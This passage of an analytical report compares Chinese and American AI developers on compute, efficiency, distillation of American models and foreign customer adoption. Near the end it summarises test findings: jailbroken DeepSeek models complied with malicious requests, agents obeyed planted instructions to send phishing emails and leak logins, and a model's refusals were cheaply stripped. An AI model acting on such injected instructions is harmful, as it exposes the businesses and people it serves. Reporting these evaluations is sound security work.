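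Electricity supply would matter much more if Chinese chip production took off, or if Washington let Chinese companies buy chips freely. Suppose America had five times as many chips as China in 2030, but a third of them were waiting for a grid connection. Its lead in working compute would be only 3.3 times. American companies could reduce that loss by building data centres abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to start operating in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. They warn, however, that war in the region could delay Emirati projects by six months to a year.

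## Efficiency, distillation and dependence on American models

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was only about six months behind the frontier. It isn't obvious how a company can stay so close while spending less than a tenth as much on compute.

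Part of the answer is that a tenfold gap in compute is worth less time than it sounds. Suppose the leading developers' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows by a factor of g each year. A rival that knows the same methods but has only 1/R of the compute would trail by

lag in months = 12 × log R / log g.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is a guess, a tenfold compute gap amounts to a lag of 12 months. The lag would be 17 months with fivefold growth and nine months with twentyfold growth. The better general estimates put Chinese models five or six months behind, about half the lag expected with tenfold growth. At that growth rate, the remaining six months equal about a threefold difference in compute (10^(6/12) ≈ 3.2).

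Chinese developers may have made up that factor with better engineering, with good researchers who cost less, by following published research and methods that American companies had already shown to work, or by distilling American models. They may also have tuned their models to public benchmarks, in which case the true lag is longer than the measured one and there is less to explain. Several of these explanations can be true at once. Distillation depends most on continued access to American models, so its share matters most for the independence test.

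### Fewer parameters per token and cheaper attention

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (3%) for each token, according to its technical report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so pre-training V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion). Using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as many. The real saving is much smaller, because a model that used all its parameters for every token wouldn't need 1.6 trillion of them to be as good.

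Moonshot's models are about as sparse. Kimi K2, from July 2025, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). The newer K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot's technical report. K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts, the blocks that hold most of the parameters.

DeepSeek's other large saving is in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. A text twice as long has about four times as many pairs of tokens to compare, and the model must also keep data about every earlier token in memory. V4 merges the data for neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. Some of its layers then use only the most relevant entries, while others compress the text much more and use all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that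 DeepSeek's V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens. The same memory could therefore hold ten conversations of that length instead of one, which is valuable to a company short of high-bandwidth memory. The gains are smaller on short texts.

Moonshot also made attention more efficient in K3, and let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all equally. Together with sparser experts and better training data, these changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure measures model improvement per unit of compute, so Moonshot could get the same improvement with 40% of the compute it had needed a year earlier.

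American companies have also improved, so a 2.5-fold gain by a Chinese company doesn't reduce a tenfold disadvantage to a fourfold one. All these figures compare a Chinese model with the same company's previous one. American companies publish no comparable figures for their closed models, so outsiders can't tell whose designs are more efficient.

There is some evidence against a Chinese lead in efficiency. According to scaling01, the head of the coding company Cursor said that Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models were about as large as Cursor's own model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. If that applies to Opus 4.8, Moonshot needed a model nearly twice as large to match it.

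The chip shortage probably pushed Chinese developers towards some of these savings. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group makes that case in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026), and says their algorithms cut the computing resources that attention requires by an order of magnitude. But DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their designs, and American companies can copy them. According to Epoch AI, a method can explain how China keeps up only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps its rivals.

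### Following others, and hiring

Knowing that something can be done saves a lot of failed experiments. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1 had shown that step-by-step reasoning worked. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. In biology, a small academic team that knew only the outline of DeepMind's design came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with perhaps half the compute. The team's model scored about 80% on a standard measure, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

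Copying rivals' methods has limits. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need, say, three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still need trial and error despite copying. American companies copy too, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce o1's method.

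Talent is harder to measure. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. DeepSeek can therefore hire about two people for the price of one, but it has trouble competing for researchers willing to move, because American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nathan Lambert thinks the two sides have similar access to talent. That would explain why Chinese companies are competent followers, but it doesn't give them a threefold advantage.

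### How distillation works

In its original form, which three Google researchers described in 2015, distillation trains a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next token. A company that uses a rival's model through an API gets only the finished text, so it works with that:

1. It writes or collects prompts in a field where its own model is weak.
2. It has the stronger model answer them, if possible with the reasoning written out.
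3. It throws away the bad answers.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining ones, token by token.
5. It improves the result with reinforcement learning.

The stronger model can also help in the last step by grading the weaker model's attempts. Developers can reuse a single expensive answer repeatedly, which appeals to those short of compute, as a former Alibaba engineer explained in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

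A lab can distil its own models instead of foreign ones. To build V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then used the original form of distillation to combine them into one model. Anthropic and OpenAI also distil their own larger models into smaller ones. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the phrase "distillation attack" gives a bad name to a technique that universities and ordinary businesses need, when the real offence is breaking into someone's service or using it under false pretences.

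### Who saw what

Anthropic has the most direct evidence, because the requests arrived at its own servers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

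That is good evidence that the three companies collected Claude's answers, but Anthropic could not see how they used them. Its conclusion that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models is therefore an inference, and it supports the case for the chip controls Anthropic wants.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a lot for the later stages of training, where the American open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of such examples. It is very little compared with pre-training. Moonshot's share was at most 85 billion tokens, about half a per cent of the 15.5 trillion on which it pre-trained K2.

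Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That may be a slight overstatement, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. But 150,000 exchanges spread over several kinds of experiment can't explain V4's capabilities.

The American government has made stronger claims, with less public evidence. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said many Chinese models had "watermarks" of American ones. Outside researchers replied that nobody had published proof, and some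 pointed to the technical advances Moonshot had made in Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

The timing also weakens the claim about Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and suspended access to it for part of that time. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes that Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, although it could help later models. Moonshot may well have collected Fable's answers anyway.

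On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. For most of them, the agencies listed the American models they believe the company used, and they put the total at billions of tokens across millions of requests. They may have intelligence to support this, but the advisory includes none. The agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. Scale alone can't establish that, because, as Lambert's figures suggest, a huge number of tokens can be a small part of training.

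At least one detail is also wrong or badly worded. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions in the V3 line.

Chinese researchers' own documents provide independent evidence of the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the article that AsiaOne carried. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. These papers show that distillation of American models is common and fairly open in China, but they concern research projects and smaller models, so they provide little evidence about K3 or V4.

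China's replies have varied with the audience. In July, Beijing insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), and in September the foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless". A memo from Fudan University (2026) presents the dispute as an American effort to keep AI access and competition in line with American interests. But according to one American official, when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, though they promised nothing specific.

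The regulators were right that distillation is a standard technique, as Anthropic agrees, and it isn't illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The regulators therefore answered the complaint about distillation but not the one about fraudulent accounts.

### How much compute distillation can save

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The clearest data come from DeepSeek, which trained four of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. The table gives scores in per cent.

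| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

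A student model can look much closer to its teacher than it is when tested on the wrong benchmark. On MATH, even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score, which alone would suggest that distillation saves a factor of a hundred or more. But on GPQA, which has four-option questions, the same model scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

The savings are smaller in broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of its methods, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only 56% of comparisons.

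If distillation tripled what a Chinese company could get from its compute, the gain would equal nearly six months of tenfold yearly growth, enough to explain the whole missing half-year. But Epoch AI's evidence is mostly about small student models, and K3 is one of the largest models in existence. Moonshot had to pay for K3's pre-training however much output it collected from Claude.

It also had to pay for reinforcement learning. In this stage a model learns from its own attempts, so its developer can't buy them from Anthropic, and generating them takes most of the compute. According to Lambert, distillation mainly helps before reinforcement learning begins, by teaching a model how to reason or how to behave in an unfamiliar field. Reaching the level of GLM-5.2 or K3 takes a great deal of work after that. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra,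 also describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start" and attributes the largest gains to reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, distillation should account for less of it.

Lambert notes that teams building open models have often found a smaller, unexpected model to be a better teacher than the most capable one. A developer that lost access to Claude might therefore lose less than the capability gap between Claude and the next most capable teacher suggests.

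Even so, a Chinese company that has money but is short of chips can distill answers it buys from Anthropic, which computes them on American hardware. Lambert describes this as a shortcut to more compute. Distillation helps a company with fewer chips more than it helps its rivals, so it meets Epoch AI's condition better than published designs or researchers changing employers do.

### Telling the explanations apart

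K3 often identifies itself as Claude, and Lambert attributes such slips by Chinese models to training on Claude's answers. The slips are evidence that those answers were in the training data, but they don't show how much the answers improved the model. Comparisons of models' favourite words and phrases suggest that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. These comparisons have the same limitation, because models can write in a similar style without being equally capable.

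K3's weakness at hacking looked more promising as a test of distillation. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their public answers should learn ordinary programming well and hacking badly. K3 fits this pattern, since it does very well on general coding but scores less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation, and scaling01 had proposed the same test based on GLM-5.2's results.

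Other causes could have produced the same scores. Moonshot may not have trained K3 much for hacking. A model somewhat behind the frontier also tends to fall furthest behind on the hardest tests, and ExploitBench is very hard. Suppose K3's weakness was 80% likely with heavy distillation and 60% likely without it. The result would then raise the odds that Moonshot relied heavily on distillation by only a third.

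Later models weakened the argument further. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April. By December, Britain's AI Security Institute had found K3.1 Pro on a par with Mythos 5 from June. If filtered answers had held Chinese models back, their developers had made up for it by other means within months. Reinforcement learning is a likely candidate, because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

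The pace of progress is also hard to interpret. scaling01 found that since August–October 2025, the best Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index. The three agencies date several distillation campaigns to about the same period, but developers everywhere were also turning to agents then, a field where tasks are easy to check and a follower could see what to aim for. scaling01 adds that the sample is small and covers the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may have been lucky.

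Epoch AI's broader index doesn't show this catch-up. Anthropic was improving on it by 18 points a year even without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. So Chinese progress sped up mainly on coding and agent tasks. That is evidence against a general engineering breakthrough, which should have raised both indices. It doesn't distinguish between distillation of those particular skills and practice on the benchmarks that measure them.

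The most unusual evidence on whether Chinese models are tuned to benchmarks comes from games of Risk. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) describes timed matches in which two copies of Kimi K2.6 played two copies of an older American model. Kimi was about level with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and somewhat weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 10–13 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, K2.6 was only five months behind. Few developers train for Risk, so the longer lag could be more accurate. However, GPT-5.1 also beat newer OpenAI models in these games, which suggests that the games reward speed as much as ability.

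Distillation happened on a large scale and probably helped most with reasoning and agent work, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of China's progress. Current or former insiders would know more. Two people close to Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, while an American official called it the main one.

### If access to American models ended

Only Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, has put a number on the effect. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that on 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot announced K3, he said America led by six to nine months and could have led by "a year to 18 months" without distillation. By his estimate, then, distillation cut the lead by six to nine months. At tenfold yearly growth, this implies that distillation let Chinese labs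 get three to six times as much out of their compute, which is compatible with Epoch AI's guess.

Chhabra's estimate is better read as an upper limit. Anthropic wants the US government to act against distillation, and it had already estimated a longer American lead than most measurements show. Chhabra was also describing what would have happened if Chinese companies had never distilled American models. If they lost access to those models now, they would still have everything they have learned, as well as strong Chinese models to use as teachers.

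Different sources of progress would fare differently:

| Source of progress | After a cut-off |
|---|---|
| Sparse models and cheaper attention | Unaffected |
| Researchers | Unaffected |
| Published research and known results | Mostly unaffected, since American companies would still announce what their models can do |
| Training data from American models | Lost, then partly replaced by Chinese models and human experts |
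| American tools for programming | Lost, with good Chinese substitutes |

The last row concerns more than training data, because the three agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and check its own software. K3 would now be a reasonable replacement for some of that work. scaling01 reports that it matches Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

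Human experts could replace some of the lost data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* points out that China has plenty of people able to write it, and that developers, including Zyphra, prefer distillation because experts are slow and expensive. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, similarly expects a temporary setback. He thinks it would most hurt independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have nothing comparable to ByteDance's video data or the data Xiaomi gets from its devices.

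Losing access to American models would hold Chinese labs back longest in new fields. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A few good answers from a frontier model can help a lab that is behind get started in such a field, and no Chinese model could yet provide them.

If distillation now makes a Chinese developer's compute go 1.5 to three times as far, losing it would set the developer back about two to six months at tenfold yearly growth. A developer that trails by five months today would then trail by seven to eleven. It would keep progressing but would fail the capability test until it had rebuilt its supply of data. The two-to-six-month estimate is a guess, and the one available case can't narrow it, because better defences against distillation were only part of the reason given for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

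Chinese developers are unlikely to lose all access to American models while American companies sell them widely. Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that facilitate distillation, and Lambert thinks fully preventing it is almost impossible. American companies could limit distillation further by restricting their best models to internal use or selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but they would give up sales. Losing access would hurt Chinese developers most if the US government also enforced its chip rules, because they would need more of their own compute to replace the answers they had been buying.

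## Whether customers outside China will buy

Companies outside China already use Chinese models widely, but most of that use earns the developers little or nothing because open models are free to download. To fund its next model, a Chinese developer needs paying foreign customers, and those customers must be able to justify the choice to their lawyers and governments.

### What the adoption figures count

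Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository of open models in the year to November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Download counts don't show how much a model is used. A student who tries a model once counts the same as a bank that runs it a million times a day, while a company whose software fetches a new copy for every server counts many times. Developers had also published 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. They evidently like Qwen as a starting point, but a published adaptation may have no users.

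Traffic on a marketplace is a better measure because it counts work that models actually did. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from the Bank of Italy, estimates weekly use on OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
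| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026 the American companies' traffic nearly tripled, while everyone else's, which includes American open models as well as Chinese models, grew almost sixteenfold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

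The American companies' share of spending is much larger than their share of tokens. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter traffic in mid-2025, when closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, customers would have spent about $24.5 million on the four American companies' tokens in the July 2026 week and about $10.3 million on all the others. The Americans would have had 70% of the spending with 23% of the traffic. Their true share of spending was probably lower, because some open models, including Kimi K3, now cost far more than $0.23.

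The same calculation puts spending on the whole marketplace at about $1.8 billion a year. That is a small fraction of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, so OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market.

Mozilla's developer survey, which covers more of the world, found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Closed models were ahead only in South America and Western Europe. Chinese developers publish open models, but the survey does not separate these from other open models, so it is only indirect evidence of demand for them. It also has no separate results for Africa or the Gulf.

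Open models struggle to get from a trial to daily use. They reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed models. More developers named the cost of computing (27%) or security, privacy or legal compliance (26%) as a problem than named inadequate performance (17%). The share naming security, privacy or legal compliance was highest in South Asia, at 39%.

Some of the demand in poorer countries will never produce revenue for a model supplier. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A small downloadable model suits them better than any paid online service, American or Chinese.

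### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House committees spent seven months examining three American companies, and their findings show that large-scale use can be worth little to the developer. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the customised Qwen models it runs on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

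Even if Airbnb had paid Alibaba, it would not have been a large customer. If each of those 330,000 daily jobs took 5,000 tokens, at $2 per million tokens (roughly the price of Qwen4-Max when most of the tokens are input), the bill would be $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Alibaba's model division lost more than a thousand times that annual amount in a single quarter.

DoorDash told the committees that its staff had tried models from at least six Chinese companies. It had spent at least $5,000 on computing for each of 25 families of Chinese models it deployed, a low threshold for a company of its size. Replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

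Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. Many programmers must have used a Chinese model without knowing it, so surveys that ask people which models they use will undercount the use of Chinese models.

The House Homeland Security Committee, which fears a repeat of Huawei, argues that AI models are even harder to trace than telecoms equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. That is a fair point, and Cursor is a good example. The evidence that customers become dependent on Chinese models is much weaker. DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models at once, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or Beijing does later.

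Habit could still make customers somewhat dependent on a model. A company that has written its prompts and tests for one model will find it easiest to upgrade to that model's successor. But a large enough saving can outweigh habit. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and it could leave DeepSeek for a cheaper model too.

### The cost of a finished task

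Companies mostly give cost as their reason for choosing Chinese models. The usual comparison is the price per million tokens, which can mislead because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job and fail at different rates. A better measure is

cost per finished task = (tokens × price per token + cost of checking) / share of attempts that succeed.

CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

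The range is this wide partly because the two companies price each kind of token differently. V4 charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice the American model's $0.75. But it charged a fifth of the American model's price for input that had already been processed and stored, and 23% less for output. V4's prices are therefore more competitive for an agent that rereads the same files hundreds of times than for a service that reads each document once.

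These results date from May 2026. DeepSeek had become much more competitive since September 2025, when CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Then in August 2026, according to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Even the smallest increase would take V4 Pro's output price from $3.48 to $8, well above GPT-5.4 mini's $4.50. Customers can look for a cheaper host, since DeepSeek's licence lets anyone sell the model.

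Kimi K3 is the more important case because it competes with the best American models. Taboga compares its list price with what Artificial Analysis paid to run its whole Intelligence Index:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the whole index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
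| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3's apparent discount against GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks at each step towards a finished task:

1. K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, and its input tokens 60% as much.
2. K3 wrote about 130 million tokens for the index, twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, those alone cost $1,950.
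3. The whole index cost 29% less with K3 than with Sol, a much smaller saving than the token prices suggest.
4. On Artificial Analysis's average cost per task, $0.95 against $1.06, K3 was only 10% cheaper. The average probably gives the tests different weights.
5. Suppose K3 succeeds on 70% of a company's tasks and Sol on 75%. A finished task then costs $1.36 with K3 and $1.41 with Sol, a saving of 4%.
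6. If an employee also spends a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the cost is $2.79 with K3 and $2.75 with Sol.

The success rates and the checking cost are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. If checking costs a dollar per attempt, K3 is cheaper only if it succeeds at least 95% as often as Sol. K3 also generates text at half Sol's speed. Taboga concludes that K3 had no clear economic advantage over its American rivals. That is right for Sol but too harsh for Fable 5, because running the index on K3 cost less than half as much as running it on Fable 5.

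Moonshot has chosen to charge more. In January 2026 its K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, a quarter of the price of GPT-5.2, according to Luong, who counts three input tokens for every output token. Its K3 costs $6 by the same method, five times as much. GLM-5.2 is still cheap, but xAI's Grok 4.5, an American model, is also cheap and cost less to test.

Low prices matter most for high-volume work that needs little human checking, such as Airbnb's summaries. Taboga cites one developer who estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. Customers have much less reason to switch for difficult work that an expert has to review.

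### Who gets paid when an open model is used

Many customers who choose a Chinese model pay an American company for it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) counts at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that host DeepSeek's latest model. Specialist American hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models on American chips. Nvidia publishes guides to running these models on its hardware.

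China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, but a customer in Brazil or the Gulf can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips that an American cloud company installed nearby. This solves much of the Chinese developers' supply problem. Washington's November rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies, but it does not stop a Brazilian bank from running K3.

The developer's share depends on how the customer gets the model:

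| How the customer uses the model | Whom the customer pays | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | The developer | The full price, out of which it pays for chips |
| DeepSeek V4 from an American cloud | The cloud company | Nothing |
| Kimi K3 from a large cloud | The cloud company | A share of revenue, if the two agree on one |
| A downloaded model on the customer's own servers | Suppliers of chips and power | Usually nothing |

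Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). At that rate, the three companies would have to sell $1 billion of K3 a year for Moonshot to receive $300 million, which equals its annual recurring revenue in June. Moonshot would need no chips to serve those customers, so most of the $300 million could go towards its next model. The talks were still at an early stage in late August.

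### New licences and closed models

Moonshot's licence terms have changed quickly. When it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name (Willison, 2026). A year later, K3's licence set a $20 million threshold for hosting companies. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore claim payment from almost all major hosts, while researchers and small companies can still use the model for free.

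MiniMax went further in April 2026 with its licence for M2.7, which, according to BestHub, required written permission for any commercial use, including paid products built on modified versions. MiniMax's later M3 has a $20 million threshold instead. The company may have found that requiring permission removed much of the appeal of an open model.

Licences give Chinese developers little protection from one another. If Moonshot charges hosts too much for K3, they can offer DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 without paying a licence fee. Investors seem to have noticed the risk from competition. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, as Moonshot announced K3, Z.ai's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's fell 17%, while those of Alibaba and Tencent, which have other businesses, hardly moved. Futures linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell only 2% and 5%. Other news also moved markets that week, so K3 cannot explain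 all of this, but the pattern fits Taboga's view that a good new open model mainly hurts companies that sell similar products and have little other business.

Chinese developers could instead stop publishing their best models. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts that China's most powerful models will become unavailable for free download. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights within two months of that article. A closed model lets its developer set the price, but it removes the best answer to foreign customers' worries about data. A bank that uses Qwen4-Max has to trust Alibaba with its data as much as it would have to trust OpenAI.

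Hosting agreements look like the best way for a Chinese developer to earn money from foreign customers who won't send it their data. They also run its models on chips it could not buy itself. It is still unclear whether the large American clouds will pay, and they have less reason to while free Chinese alternatives are available.

### Censorship, security and the law

CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek are the most detailed public evidence on whether its models can be trusted. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. When CAISI used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material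 they were working on. In simulations, they sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

These problems matter to different customers. A model that avoids discussing Taiwan is a poor choice for a newspaper or a school, but it can still summarise complaints about a holiday flat. The finding about planted instructions is the most serious for businesses, because anyone who can email a company might take over an agent that reads the message. Customers can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do, but that takes work and reduces the saving.

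The tests covered R1 and V3.1, which are now several generations old, so the results should not be applied to K3 or V4 without new tests. CAISI also published them with a statement by the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". There are more recent warnings. Moonshot itself says that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Most customers would never trigger that fault, but it is hard to test every subject that might trigger it.

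The House report also says that testers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is more a danger to the public than to Z.ai's customers, and it applies to open-weight models generally, since anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it. The chairmen give a similar example from South Korea, where an attacker who breached several financial institutions in autumn 2026 reportedly used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Korean banks need better defences whether or not they buy Chinese AI.

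Chinese law is a bigger obstacle for models that run on the developer's service. Taboga points to three laws, passed between 2017 and 2021, that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. Customers who download the model keep their data out of reach, but they have no supplier to hold responsible for failures. Banks, hospitals and governments usually want a contract that covers security, data handling and liability. American companies include much of this in their standard terms.

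A cloud company can offer some of the guarantees customers want. If a bank in São Paulo rents Moonshot's K3 from an American cloud provider, the provider can promise to keep the data in Brazil and the service running, though it may not accept liability for what Moonshot trained into the model. This arrangement makes Chinese models acceptable to more customers but leaves their developers more dependent on American hosts.

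### Bans and American open models

Governments have so far restricted Chinese AI mainly in their own offices. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule that July. American companies are allowed to use Chinese models, and some of their leaders recommend it. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase is among those who have praised the savings, according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot.

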